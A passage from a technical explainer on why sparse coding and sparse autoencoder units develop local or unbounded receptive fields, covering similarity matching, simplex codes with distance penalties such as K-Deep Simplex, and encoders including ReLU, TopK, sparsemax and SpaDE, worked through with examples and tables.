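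Sengupta and colleagues derived a specific shape from a closely related problem. They subtract a threshold from every input similarity and limit the length of each code. Pairs of inputs above the threshold then gain from having similar codes, and pairs below it gain from having no active units in common. On a circle, the resulting tuning curves are truncated cosines,

u(θ) = A[cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ]₊

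where φ is the centre of the field, ψ is its half-width, A is a constant and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. A higher threshold gives a narrower field. A threshold of zero gives ψ = 90°, which is the tuning curve max(0, cos θ) of the three-unit toy network, and a threshold of about 0.87 gives ψ = 27°. The formula satisfies a condition that any optimum must meet, and numerical solutions with a finite number of units closely matched it. On a sphere, the corresponding fields are round caps.

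Truncated cosines also improve on the boxes in the k-means version of the problem. At K = 8 they are about 54° wide and score about 0.956, so the optimum lies between 0.956 and 0.974.

| Fields at K = 8 | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite arcs per unit | 22.5° each | 0 |
| Eight separate arcs | 45° | 0.950 |
| Many overlapping boxes | 45° | 0.950 |
| Many overlapping truncated cosines | 54° | 0.956 |
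| Upper bound | – | 0.974 |

The k-means solution, which divides the circle into eight separate arcs, scores exactly as well as overlapping boxes. Such a division into non-overlapping units, known as shattering, therefore scores only 0.006 worse than truncated cosines. The argument strongly supports local fields but only weakly supports overlap between them.

In practice, overlap depends on how many units the codes have. Tepper and colleagues tried to build their solutions from explicit non-negative codes, using two rings of points with K = 8 and 100 photographs of a rotating teapot with K = 20. With exactly K units, the codes split the data into separate groups. With many more than K units, the groups became overlapping neighbourhoods and the codes reproduced Q much more accurately.

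In their own analysis of the circle, Tepper and colleagues solve for the cosine coefficients of f numerically, using 100 points. At K = 1, every input has the same code. As K rises, the codes spread apart until some of them are at right angles, and from then on non-negativity forces part of the budget into higher frequencies. At K = n, all the codes are at right angles to one another. For K between 1 and n, each row of Q has about n/K significant entries. For K = 8, that means 13 of the 100 inputs, or roughly the 45° arc of the calculation above. Tepper and colleagues therefore treat K as a setting for neighbourhood size.

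Their result concerns Q, but non-negative codes cannot always produce a suitable Q. With more than four inputs, some positive semidefinite matrices with non-negative entries are not the Gram matrix of any non-negative codes. On the circle, Tepper and colleagues prove that such codes exist when K is at most 1.5 or at least n/2. Just above 1.5, they can fail to exist. For K between 1.5 and 2, the optimal f still contains only a constant and cos δ, so every unit would need a tuning curve of the form b + c cos(θ − φ). On a continuous circle, no such curves reach the required height without going negative. For larger K, the evidence is numerical. Non-negative codes with enough units closely approximated the optimal Q.

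### What non-negativity does not do alone

A different objective can give non-negative units that are not local. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) considers non-negative codes from which a linear readout must recover a single variable exactly, while minimizing a penalty on activity and readout weights. The best units are ramps: ON units become more active as the variable rises, and OFF units as it falls. Under this objective, there is no advantage in a unit responding only to a middle range of the variable.

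Sparsity in the variable itself removes the OFF units, but it doesn't produce local units here either. If a non-negative variable I equals zero with a probability greater than ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩, the best code has only ON units, because a quiet response to the most common value saves the most energy. If the nonzero values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens when the variable is zero more than 3/7 of the time.

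Conversely, units can become local without any constraint on their sign. Luther and Seung replaced the inner product of two inputs with a Gaussian similarity, which falls off rapidly with distance. They trained 16 units on 1,600 points forming two interlocking half-moons. The Gaussian had a width of 0.3, so points a distance of 1 apart had a similarity of only 0.004. Although the units could take negative values, their preferred inputs spread out over the half-moons, and each unit plotted responded strongly only in a small region. Distant inputs count as unrelated under both methods, because non-negativity cuts off negative similarities and the Gaussian gives distant inputs a similarity near zero.

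### An online algorithm

Solving for Q directly becomes impractical for large datasets because Q has one entry for every pair of inputs. One standard solver that Tepper and colleagues tested ran out of memory at about 1,200 inputs on a computer with 128 GB. Their own faster method handled all of the several thousand images of the digit zero in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but it still had to store the whole matrix.

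*Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* gives an algorithm that processes one input at a time and never stores Q. It works with non-negative codes directly, so there is no need to check whether Q has such codes. For T inputs, each row of Q must sum to γT, and the trace may not exceed βT. After dividing Q by γT, each row sums to one and the trace is at most β/γ, so β/γ corresponds to K.

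For each input x, the network repeats two updates until they settle:

y ← [y + δ(Wx − λy − ½(1 + α)u₊ − ½(1 − α)u₋)]₊

α ← α + δ(½(u₊ − u₋)·y − γ)

It then adjusts its weights:

W ← W + η(yxᵀ − W)

u₊ ← u₊ + η((α + 1)y − u₊)

u₋ ← u₋ + η((α − 1)y − u₋)

Here δ and η are step sizes. Each row of W is a running average of past inputs, weighted by how active the unit was on each one. The term Wx therefore excites a unit when the new input resembles inputs that excited it before, so its field comes to cover neighbouring inputs. The term λy penalises activity and enforces the limit on the trace.

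The vectors u₊ and u₋ enforce the row sums. Half their difference is a running average of the codes, so ½(u₊ − u₋)·y estimates the average similarity between the current code and all the others. α rises when this estimate exceeds γ and falls when it is below γ. A higher α adds inhibition to each unit in proportion to its average activity.

The constraint on the row sums also makes the best codes independent of where the origin lies. Adding the same vector to every input changes the inner products, but it changes the objective only by a constant. Without this constraint, the data would need centring first.

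In the tests on manifolds, 100 units learned from points on rings and rabbit-shaped outlines, from an unevenly sampled ring, and from four clusters spaced around a circle. In each case the fields were localised and together covered the data. All the tests used β = 1, with γ = 0.25 (K = 4) for three of the datasets and γ = 0.05 (K = 20) for the other. At K = 4, the truncated-cosine formula predicts fields about 109° wide on an evenly sampled ring. The results are reported only as plots of Q and of the fields, without measurements of spread or overlap, so they confirm the general pattern better than they test the predicted width.

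The researchers also trained the network on 6 × 6 pixel patches from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. At γ = 0.01, the sparsest of three settings, the learned weights were sharp and localised and resembled edge detectors. At higher values of γ, they were blurred and many units duplicated each other. A linear classifier using the codes became less accurate as γ/β rose and more accurate as the number of units grew. Its results were competitive with those of k-means. Pehlevan and Chklovskii report a similarly small difference for an earlier network of this family, which reached 80.4% on CIFAR-10, against 79.6% for k-means.

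Each of these edge detectors responds to a small area of the image, but the experiment did not test whether each responds to a small region of the manifold of patches, so its results are not direct evidence for or against the circle argument.

### Where the argument stops

The exact results depend on symmetry, which real data lack, but experiments suggest that local fields still form when the data are moderately asymmetric. Sengupta and colleagues deformed the outline of a rabbit step by step into a circle, and separately varied the density of points on a circle from nearly even to tightly clustered. Local fields covered the data in both series, although when the points were most tightly clustered, each cluster became a separate group. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) applies non-negative similarity matching to 71 photographs of a shoe, taken at 5° intervals as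 it turned. The 100 units learned to respond to particular ranges of angle and together covered the rotation.

The circle calculation also covers only one manifold. Numerical experiments extend it to datasets with several manifolds, but only where each input lies on just one. For two rings, the solution of Tepper and colleagues split into two independent blocks, with no similarity between inputs on different rings. For 144 photographs of a lamp and a toy horse, it recovered a separate closed loop of viewpoints for each object. In *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019), the fields overlap along each of two spiral arcs but, again, never extend from one arc to the other. None of these experiments used inputs that are sums of points from several manifolds, as happens with superposition in a language model's activations.

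Knowing Q fully may still not determine the tuning curves. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if the tuning curves differ enough, any rotation other than a reordering of the units makes some activity negative, so the optimal Q allows only one set of units. Two well-separated place-like fields met this condition. When the researchers moved the fields closer together until they overlapped, they found a rotation that produced two different non-negative tuning curves with the same Q. Similarity matching with many units predicts this kind of overlap. Q constrains locality more reliably than the exact shape of the tuning curves, because when Q is zero for a pair of inputs, no unit in any non-negative rotation can respond to both.

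The proofs do not limit the number of units, and Dorrell and colleagues need more units than inputs to guarantee that their problem has no inferior local optima. A sparse autoencoder has far fewer units than training inputs, and it minimises reconstruction error with no term that rewards similar codes for similar inputs, so the argument does not apply to it directly. Local fields can also arise without similarity matching, since place-like units appear in networks whose codes do not preserve similarity.

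The row-sum constraint applies to the similarities in Q, not to the codes. A row of Q sums to one when the inner product of that input's code with the average code equals 1/n. If all units are equally active on average, as on the circle, every code therefore has the same total activity, much like codes on the probability simplex. With uneven data, total activity can differ between inputs even though every row of Q sums to one. If k-means divides 100 inputs into groups of 75 and 25, for example, each input has one active unit, whose activity is 1/√75, or about 0.115, for inputs in the large group and 1/√25, or 0.2, for those in the small one.

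## What the simplex constraint does, and why it needs a distance penalty

Simplex codes may not be local when a network learns by reconstruction instead of similarity matching. An autoencoder can keep its codes on the simplex and reconstruct every input perfectly while its units respond almost everywhere in the input space.

### Weighted averages of landmarks

With a simplex code, the decoder outputs a weighted average of the landmarks a₁ to aₘ. The set of all such averages is the landmarks' convex hull. On a line, the hull is the segment between the two outermost landmarks. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The decoder can match any input inside the hull exactly, but for an input outside, its closest approximation is the nearest point of the hull.

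A point in a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners in only one way. The same holds for d + 1 landmarks in d dimensions, unless they all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. With more landmarks, infinitely many codes give zero reconstruction error for an input in the interior of the convex hull.

Even a unique code need not be local. For the same circle of radius one, three landmarks 120° apart, each at a distance of 2 from the centre, form a triangle that just encloses the circle, so reconstruction is perfect. The unit whose landmark is at angle φ has activity (1 + cos(θ − φ))/3, which is positive everywhere except directly opposite the landmark. Similarity matching gave the same broad tuning curve at K = 1.5.

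The result changes if landmarks cannot lie outside the circle. In *Representing Data by a Mixture of Activated Simplices*, Wang, Flynn and colleagues (2014) scale every input to length one and limit landmarks to at most that length. The nearest point of the hull then lies on one of its boundary faces, and only the landmarks at that face's corners are active. Eight landmarks evenly spaced around the circle form an octagon, and each is active on 90° of the circle. The code is sparse and local without any penalty, but only because the data lie on a curve that bulges outwards and the landmarks have a maximum length. This approach does not help with data on a straight line or in a filled disc.

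### Why an l1 penalty does nothing

An l1 penalty, the usual way to reduce the number of active units in a code, has no effect on training when codes are constrained to the simplex. The absolute activities of every such code sum to 1, so adding λ‖z‖₁ to the loss only adds the constant λ.

*Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li, Rangapuram and Slawski, 2016) shows that other convex penalties have a similar problem. A penalty that promotes sparsity should be lower for each code with a single active unit than for the uniform code, in which all m units have an activity of 1/m. No convex penalty can meet this requirement, because the uniform code is the average of the m single-unit codes, and a convex penalty is never higher at the average of several codes than the average of its values at those codes.

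Li and colleagues propose a non-convex alternative, which subtracts a multiple of Σzⱼ² from the loss. This sum is largest when one unit has all the activity. They advise against the workaround of dropping the sum constraint, applying an l1 penalty and rescaling the result to sum to one. In their experiments, this gave considerably larger errors than minimising the loss on the simplex with no penalty. The simplex constraint therefore provides some regularisation by itself, though the code may have many more active units than necessary.

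Reconstruction error also influences where the landmarks go. Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, learns landmarks for simplex codes and requires each landmark to be a weighted average of data points. The landmarks therefore cannot move beyond the data, and the error is lowest when they sit at its extremes. For inputs x spread evenly between 0 and 3, landmarks at 0 and 3 reconstruct every input perfectly, so adding landmarks between them cannot reduce the error. The two units have activities of 1 − x/3 and x/3, which are ramps that cover the whole interval. Wang and colleagues note that on curved data, too, archetypal analysis finds the extremes but misses detail in the interior.

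### Four landmarks on a line

The distance penalty charges each unit's activity by the squared distance between the input and that unit's landmark:

Σⱼ zⱼ‖x − aⱼ‖²

Suppose the landmarks are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the input is 1.5. Equal weights on 1 and 2 reconstruct it exactly, as do equal weights on 0 and 3. The penalty is ½·0.5² + ½·0.5² = 0.25 for the nearby pair and ½·1.5² + ½·1.5² = 2.25 for the distant one. All other exact codes have penalties between these two values.

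| Activities at 0, 1, 2, 3 | l1 norm | Sum of squares | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, ½, ½, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ¼, 0, ¾, 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0, ¾, 0, ¼ | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| ½, 0, 0, ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Four of these codes have two active units, so counting active units cannot identify the local one. The two lopsided codes have the highest sum of squares, and each uses a landmark 1.5 away from the input. A penalty can therefore promote sparsity and still select a code that isn't local.

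The code can be read as a probability distribution over the landmarks. If reconstruction is exact, the mean of this distribution is the input and the distance penalty is its variance. The best code is then the distribution with that mean and the smallest variance.

The distance penalty is linear in z, and therefore convex, but it is consistent with the result of Li and colleagues because it isn't lower for every single-unit code than for the uniform code. With the input at 1.5, the penalty is 2.25 for a code active only at landmark 0 and 1.25 for the uniform code. Sparsity comes from penalizing far landmarks more than near ones, not from penalizing the number of active units.

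For an input between two neighbouring landmarks, the best exact code uses only those two. As the input moves from the landmark at 1 to the landmark at 2, the activity of the first unit falls linearly from 1 to 0 while that of the second rises from 0 to 1. Each tuning curve is therefore a triangle that peaks at the unit's own landmark and reaches zero at the neighbouring landmarks on either side. Adding more landmarks makes the triangles narrower, so the number of landmarks controls the width of the fields here, as K does in similarity matching.

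The penalty also makes the inner landmarks useful. For an input x between landmarks a and b, the penalty is (x − a)(b − x). If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 3, this averages 1.5 when only the landmarks at 0 and 3 are in use. Adding landmarks at 1 and 2 reduces the average to 1/6, and no other placement of four landmarks that allows exact reconstruction gives a lower average.

Distance penalties were used before they were applied on the simplex. In *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009) approximated each point on a manifold by a combination of nearby anchor points and used the weights as its coordinates. They did this to make learning easier, since a non-linear function of the data can be nearly linear in these coordinates. Locality-constrained linear coding (2010) penalized each squared activity by a factor that grows exponentially with distance,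 which tends to make distant units weak but not exactly zero. In both methods the activities sum to one but may be negative.

### K-Deep Simplex

Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues (2023), in *K-Deep Simplex*, combine the distance penalty with simplex codes and learned landmarks. For inputs x₁ to xₙ with codes z₁ to zₙ, they minimise

Σᵢ [½‖xᵢ − Azᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − aⱼ‖²]

where the columns of A are the landmarks and every code lies on the simplex. The setting λ determines how much accuracy the network gives up for locality.

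On the line, with a distance penalty of weight λ and an input x between 1 and 2, the best activity of the unit at 2 is ½ + (1 + 2λ)(x − 1.5), cut off at 0 and 1, and the activity of the unit at 1 is one minus that. When λ is very small, this gives the tents. At λ = 0.5, two units are active only in the middle half of each gap between landmarks, and each tuning curve has a flat top. At λ = 5, this region shrinks to an eleventh of the gap. Raising λ therefore moves the code from overlapping fields towards shattering, and the reconstruction towards the nearest landmark.

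In the limit of large λ, the method becomes k-means. Without the reconstruction term, the code with the lowest distance penalty gives all the activity to the nearest landmark. The best position for each landmark is then the mean of the inputs assigned to it.

The penalty is also closely related to similarity matching. If the inputs and landmarks are the nodes of a graph, and an edge of weight zᵢⱼ joins input i to landmark j, then the penalty is the sum of the squared edge lengths, each multiplied by its weight. This sum is a standard measure of smoothness on a graph and can be written using a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The k-means version of similarity matching minimises the same kind of sum, ½ΣQᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over pairs of inputs. K-Deep Simplex instead pairs each input with landmarks, so it doesn't need to store Q. Many earlier methods fixed the graph before training, but here the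 graph changes as the network learns, because the codes are the edge weights.

Training alternates between two steps. With the landmarks fixed, the network finds a code for each input by repeating the update

z ← P(z − α[Aᵀ(Az − x) + λc])

where α is a step size, cⱼ = ‖x − aⱼ‖² and P is sparsemax, which returns the nearest point of the simplex. (The actual algorithm adds a momentum term for speed.) The product AᵀA inside the brackets lets units compete, since a unit receives less drive if others have already accounted for the input. With the codes fixed, the network moves the landmarks to reduce the same loss. This second problem has a unique solution as long as λ is above zero and every unit is active on at least one input. Without the penalty, the solution may not be unique.

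Tasissa and colleagues turn this into an autoencoder by unrolling the repeated update into the layers of a network. Each layer performs one update, all the layers use the same landmarks, and a linear decoder multiplies the final code by A. Backpropagation through the whole network trains the landmarks. Sparsemax is easy to include in the network because it amounts to adding the same number to every entry and applying ReLU. The network used for handwritten digits had 100 such layers, whereas a typical sparse autoencoder computes its code in a single step. SpaDE, an autoencoder proposed by Hindupur and colleagues, also applies sparsemax to distances from landmarks, but only once.

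### The Delaunay theorem

On a line, the penalty selects the two landmarks on either side of the input. Delaunay triangulation extends the idea of "on either side" to more dimensions. A triangulation divides the convex hull of the landmarks into cells with landmarks at their corners. The cells are segments on a line, triangles in the plane, and tetrahedra in space. It is a Delaunay triangulation if no landmark lies inside the circle or sphere through any cell's corners.

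Tasissa and colleagues prove that if an input lies inside a cell, the exact code with the lowest distance penalty is active on that cell's d + 1 corners and nowhere else. The proof uses an identity that holds for every exact code and any point c:

Σⱼ zⱼ‖x − aⱼ‖² = Σⱼ zⱼ‖aⱼ − c‖² − ‖x − c‖²

Let c be the centre of the sphere through the cell's corners, and R its radius. The last term is the same for every exact code. In the sum before it, each corner is at squared distance R² from c and every other landmark is farther away, so any activity outside the corners raises the penalty. For the input 1.5, the centre is also 1.5 and R² is 0.25, while landmarks 0 and 3 are at squared distance 2.25.

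The theorem assumes that the landmarks are fixed and in general position, meaning they span all d dimensions and no d + 2 of them lie on one sphere. The paper describes the data as generated from a Delaunay triangulation, but the theorem covers any input strictly inside a cell. Knowing the landmarks is the stronger assumption, because the theorem doesn't show that training will find good ones.

Tasissa, Tankala and Ba (2021), in *Weighed l1 on the simplex*, also tried to relate the penalty to a weighted count of active landmarks. Their proof fails if the number of active landmarks can vary. The later paper repairs the proof by replacing the weighted count with the average squared distance from c to the active landmarks.

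K-Deep Simplex doesn't require exact reconstruction, so the theorem does not apply directly to its loss. For that loss, Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa (2024) prove in *Locality Regularized Reconstruction* that with landmarks in general position, the best code has at most d + 1 active units for every positive λ. If λ is small enough, the active units are corners of the cell that contains the input, and if it is large, only the nearest landmark remains active. Their bound for small λ is conservative. For the input 1.25 on the line, it requires λ to be below about 0.02, but both neighbouring units stay active until λ reaches 0.5. In their tests with ten random landmarks in a square, much larger values also worked.

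General position matters because, as Mueller and colleagues show, every exact code has the same penalty when the landmarks lie on a common sphere, so the penalty can't be used to select one. For example, if four landmarks are at the corners of a square and an input is at its centre, either diagonal pair or all four corners together can reconstruct the input with the same penalty. The same ambiguity occurs for inputs in every cell of a regular grid of landmarks.

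The code is also sensitive to the shape of the cells. Tasissa and colleagues prove that if noise moves an input within its cell, the code changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. The constant can be large for long, thin triangles, so two almost identical inputs may have quite different codes. Their proof doesn't cover noise that pushes an input into a neighbouring cell.

The bound of d + 1 is weak in high dimensions because it depends on the dimension of the space that holds the data, not on the intrinsic dimension of the manifold. For Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional vectors, it would allow 4,097 active units.

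### Experiments

Tasissa and colleagues trained K-Deep Simplex on noisy two-dimensional points from a circle and from two interlocking half-moons. The learned landmarks lay along the curves, and a few of them were enough to reconstruct each point, apart from the noise. For the half-moons, the network used 24 landmarks and λ = 5.

Most of the other tests measure clustering. Two inputs count as similar if their codes share active units, and spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, divides the graph of these similarities into groups. Accuracy is the share of inputs in the right group under the best matching of groups to true labels.

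The largest test used about 35,000 MNIST images of the digits 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Its 500 landmarks started as randomly chosen data points. After training, most images had at most five active units, and clustering accuracy was about 99%. The other datasets contained photographs of two faces under varying light and an aerial image of six kinds of crop.

| Data | K-Deep Simplex | k-means | Best other method |
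|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 99.9% | 75.6% | 95.0% |
| Five MNIST digits | 98.6% | 88.7% | 98.0% |
| Two faces | 100% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Six crops | 88.1% | 77.4% | 84.7% |

The comparison with k-means is uneven because k-means had only one landmark per group. The advantage on the digits was 0.6 percentage points over another method that also used many landmarks. An earlier version of the paper reports 86% on all ten digits. According to that version, the researchers chose the settings by informal search, tried three ways of scaling the data and reported the best result for each method, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

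The Delaunay theorem cannot explain the sparsity of the digit codes. The images have 784 pixels, so a triangulation of the full space would need at least 785 landmarks, but the network had only 500. If none of those 500 is a combination of the others with weights summing to one, each point in their hull has only one exact code, so the penalty cannot select a sparser one. The sparsity probably comes from images that lie outside the hull and from the loss of accuracy at λ = 0.5.

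Clustering accuracy doesn't test whether the units are interpretable. A unit that responded to two very different ways of writing a 7 would be hard to describe and wouldn't be local, but it would help the clustering by linking two groups of sevens. A unit for slanted strokes would be easy to describe, but it would lower the accuracy by linking different digits. The landmarks are better evidence because each is an image that a person can look at, but a recognisable landmark only shows where a unit's field is centred. The researchers don't report how far the field spreads or show the images that activate the unit weakly, so its extent is unknown.

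## How the encoder determines the shape of a receptive field

Unlike K-Deep Simplex, most sparse autoencoders compute the code in a single step. The formula for that step limits the shapes a receptive field can take, regardless of what the network has learned. For example, a ReLU unit cannot respond only to the middle section of a straight line through the input space.

### Encoders as projections

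Hindupur and colleagues describe ReLU, TopK and sparsemax as functions that move the vector v = Wx + b to the nearest point of an allowed set S. A vector already in S stays where it is, and any other vector moves to the boundary of S. Many units output zero because that boundary has edges and corners where some coordinates are zero. A unit's receptive field contains the inputs mapped to a point of S where that unit's coordinate is positive.

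JumpReLU, another encoder in common use on language models, keeps every value that reaches a threshold θ and sets the others to zero. It is not a projection itself, but Hindupur and colleagues build it from two of them:

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ·H(v − θ)

Here H is a step function, equal to 1 for inputs of zero or more and 0 for negative inputs. With θ = 1, a value of 3 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, and a value of 0.5 becomes 0. Applying H is the same as adding 1/2 to the input and projecting the result onto the two points 0 and 1.

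*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) adds a penalty R to the distance instead of using the two-part construction. The encoder then returns the non-negative π that minimises ½‖π − v‖² + R(π). If R adds λ for each active unit, keeping a positive value vᵢ adds λ to the objective and setting it to zero adds vᵢ²/2, so the unit stays active only when vᵢ exceeds √(2λ), which is the JumpReLU rule. An l1 penalty gives a ReLU that first subtracts λ from every value, and allowing at most k active units gives TopK. *AbsTopK* also shows that each of these encoders is the first step of a standard iterative algorithm for sparse coding, starting from an all-zero code, with learned weights in place of the ones the algorithm would use.

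For a fixed set of active units, each of these encoders is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided pieces, one for each possible set of active units. A unit's receptive field is the union of the pieces in which it is active.

### Half-spaces for ReLU and JumpReLU

A ReLU unit is active when w·x + b > 0, so its receptive field is a half-space, meaning every input on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU unit's receptive field is also a half-space, but its boundary is at w·x + b = θ. As an input crosses the boundary, a ReLU unit's activity rises gradually from zero, while a JumpReLU unit's activity jumps from zero to θ.

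A half-space is unbounded, but it may contain only a small part of the data. If the inputs lie on a circle of radius one, and a unit has offset −cos ψ and a weight vector of length one pointing at angle φ, then its tuning curve is [cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ]₊, where θ is now the angle of the input. This is the truncated cosine that Sengupta and colleagues derived from similarity matching. ReLU units can tile a circle with local fields because a straight line can cut off a short arc anywhere on the circle.

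Along a straight line, a ReLU unit is active everywhere on one side of a threshold, so its tuning curve must be a ramp. On Llama's line of temperatures, a ReLU unit could respond just to those between 60 and 70 degrees only if the line bends. Nor can it isolate a cluster of data surrounded by other clusters. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from all the other data.

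### Pyramids for TopK

A TopK unit is active when its value is positive and among the k largest. If the encoder has no offsets, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every value by that number, so the same units stay active. Each piece of the input space is therefore an infinite pyramid with its tip at the origin, and a receptive field is a union of such pyramids. In the toy network with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), setting k = 1 reduces the first unit's field from the right half of the plane to the wedge between −90° and 45°, because the second unit has a larger value beyond 45°. The inputs (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) both activate the first unit because they lie in the same direction.

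Many TopK encoders subtract one learned vector from every input before computing the values. This moves the tip of the pyramids without changing their shape. A unit in such an encoder can match a concept only if the concept occupies its own range of directions from the tip.

If a unit's activity can be negative, the unit has a second receptive field on the opposite side of the origin. The AbsTopK encoder of Zhu and colleagues keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes, whatever their sign. One of its units was positive for "man" and negative for "woman", a contrast that would require two ordinary TopK units.

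Giving each unit its own offset changes the geometry much more. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that the pieces of a general TopK encoder form a kth-order power diagram. An ordinary power diagram assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance, after subtracting a weight that may differ between centres. The kth-order version groups points by their k best centres. The connection is easy to check for k = 1, since the unit with the largest wᵢ·x + bᵢ is also the one with the smallest

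‖x − wᵢ‖² − (‖wᵢ‖² + 2bᵢ)

If every offset bᵢ equals −½‖wᵢ‖², the winner is the unit whose weight vector is nearest to the input. For example, if the inputs lie on a line and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, the middle unit wins between 0.5 and 1.5. All three offsets may need the same constant added to keep the winning value positive, but this doesn't affect the ranking. TopK units can therefore have bounded fields, and the pyramids come from leaving out the individual offsets rather than from choosing the k largest values.

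### How sparsemax sets its threshold

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every value before applying ReLU, and it chooses τ so that the activities sum to one. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the standard way to find τ. The method sorts the values from largest to smallest and, for each r, computes a candidate threshold from the r largest values, (their sum − 1)/r. It then sets τ to the candidate for the largest r at which the rth value still exceeds the candidate.

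For the values (0.9, 0.6, 0), the candidates for τ are −0.1, 0.25 and about 0.17. The second value, 0.6, exceeds 0.25, but the third value, 0, does not exceed 0.17. So τ = 0.25 and the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). This threshold depends on the input and on the other units, whereas the offset of an ordinary ReLU unit is fixed.

Adding the same number to every value does not change the code, because τ rises by that number too. The scale of the values, however, controls how sparse the code is. Multiplying (0.9, 0.6, 0) by ten gives the code (1, 0, 0), while dividing it by ten gives about (0.37, 0.34, 0.28), with all three units active.

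Wang, Zhang and colleagues apply sparsemax to dot products between the input and vectors derived from the atoms. On activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, their network with 3,072 units had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.005, compared with 0.014 for TopK. With 24,576 units, the errors were 0.039 for sparsemax and 0.055 for TopK. Sparsemax does not fix the number of active units in advance, so part of this advantage may come from using more of them. Still, the results show that a sparsemax code can reconstruct a language model's activations well.

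### SpaDE on a line

SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, is the encoder that Hindupur and colleagues designed to give units more flexible fields. It applies sparsemax to negative scaled squared distances:

z = sparsemax(−β‖x − w₁‖², …, −β‖x − wₘ‖²)

The vectors w₁ to wₘ are landmarks, and the scale β is a learned positive number. The decoder has its own copy of the landmarks, which starts equal to the encoder's but can become different during training. The training loss includes the distance penalty from K-Deep Simplex, which pulls the encoder's landmarks towards the data.

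Suppose the landmarks are at 0, 1 and 2, and β = 2. For an input x, the three values are −2x², −2(x − 1)² and −2(x − 2)². Adding 2x² to all of them leaves the code unchanged and turns them into 0, 4x − 2 and 8x − 8. The x² terms cancel, so the activities are piecewise linear in x.

Two neighbouring units are both active when their values differ by less than 1. For the units at 0 and 1, the difference is 4x − 2, which is between −1 and 1 when x is between 0.25 and 0.75. In this range the unit at 1 has activity 2x − 0.5, which rises from 0 to 1. Its activity stays at 1 until x = 1.25, then falls to 0 at x = 1.75 as the activity of the unit at 2 rises.

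| Input x | Unit at 0 | Unit at 1 | Unit at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle unit's receptive field runs from 0.25 to 1.75, and no ReLU unit could have a bounded field like this on a line. The outer fields are unbounded, with the unit at 0 active for every x below 0.75 and the unit at 2 active for every x above 1.25.

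An input of 1,000 is far from all three landmarks, yet the unit at 2 responds with full activity. Some unit must respond because the activities have to sum to one. A SpaDE unit fires when its landmark is closer to the input than the others are, even if that landmark is far away. High activity is therefore weak evidence that an input resembles the ones that usually activate the unit. Reconstruction error is a better way to detect an unusual input. In this example, the decoder would return 2 for an input of 1,000, an error of 998.

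The middle unit also affects the shapes of its neighbours' fields. Without it, the field of the unit at 0 would extend to 1.125 instead of 0.75. A SpaDE unit's field therefore depends on the positions of all nearby landmarks, and the same unit might have a broader or narrower field in a network of a different size.

With evenly spaced landmarks, these tuning curves are the same as those of K-Deep Simplex at λ = 0.5. At β = 1 they become the triangles that K-Deep Simplex produces when λ is close to zero. The two methods differ when β is lower. At β = 0.5, an input exactly on the middle landmark gives the code (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), while K-Deep Simplex would use only the middle unit. SpaDE's code minimises the distance penalty plus ‖z‖²/(2β), without a reconstruction term. The second term favours spreading activity over several landmarks, so a small β, which makes this term large, produces wide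 fields.

### SpaDE in more dimensions

The squares cancel in any number of dimensions. Expanding the distance gives

−β‖x − wᵢ‖² = −β‖x‖² + 2βwᵢ·x − β‖wᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every unit, so it doesn't affect sparsemax's output. The remaining terms are a linear map and a separate offset for each unit, −β‖wᵢ‖². SpaDE is therefore a projection encoder like the others, although it looks quadratic. Hindupur and colleagues make the same point by writing it as a ReLU encoder whose weights and offsets stay constant as long as the same units are active. With the same kind of offset, a TopK encoder could select the k nearest landmarks.

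In general, a SpaDE unit is active when the squared distance from the input to its landmark is less than 1/(βn) plus the average squared distance from the input to the landmarks of all n active units. Its receptive field is a union of flat-sided pieces around the landmark.

| Encoder | Receptive field | A unit can match a concept if |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | a flat boundary separates it from other data |
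| TopK without individual offsets | Union of pyramids with a common tip | it has its own range of directions |
| SpaDE | Union of flat-sided pieces around a landmark | it is far enough from other data |

Bounded fields become rare as the number of dimensions grows. A field is unbounded if its landmark is a corner of the landmarks' convex hull, as 0 and 2 are on the line, and in many dimensions most or all landmarks can be corners. The DINOv2 experiment below used 200 units for vectors with 768 entries, and 200 points in general position in that space are all corners of their hull. Every field in that network therefore extends to infinity in some direction, so any locality has to come from where the data lie.

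### Tests on clusters

Hindupur and colleagues compared ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE in four experiments, using F1 to measure how well a unit's field matched a labelled group of inputs.

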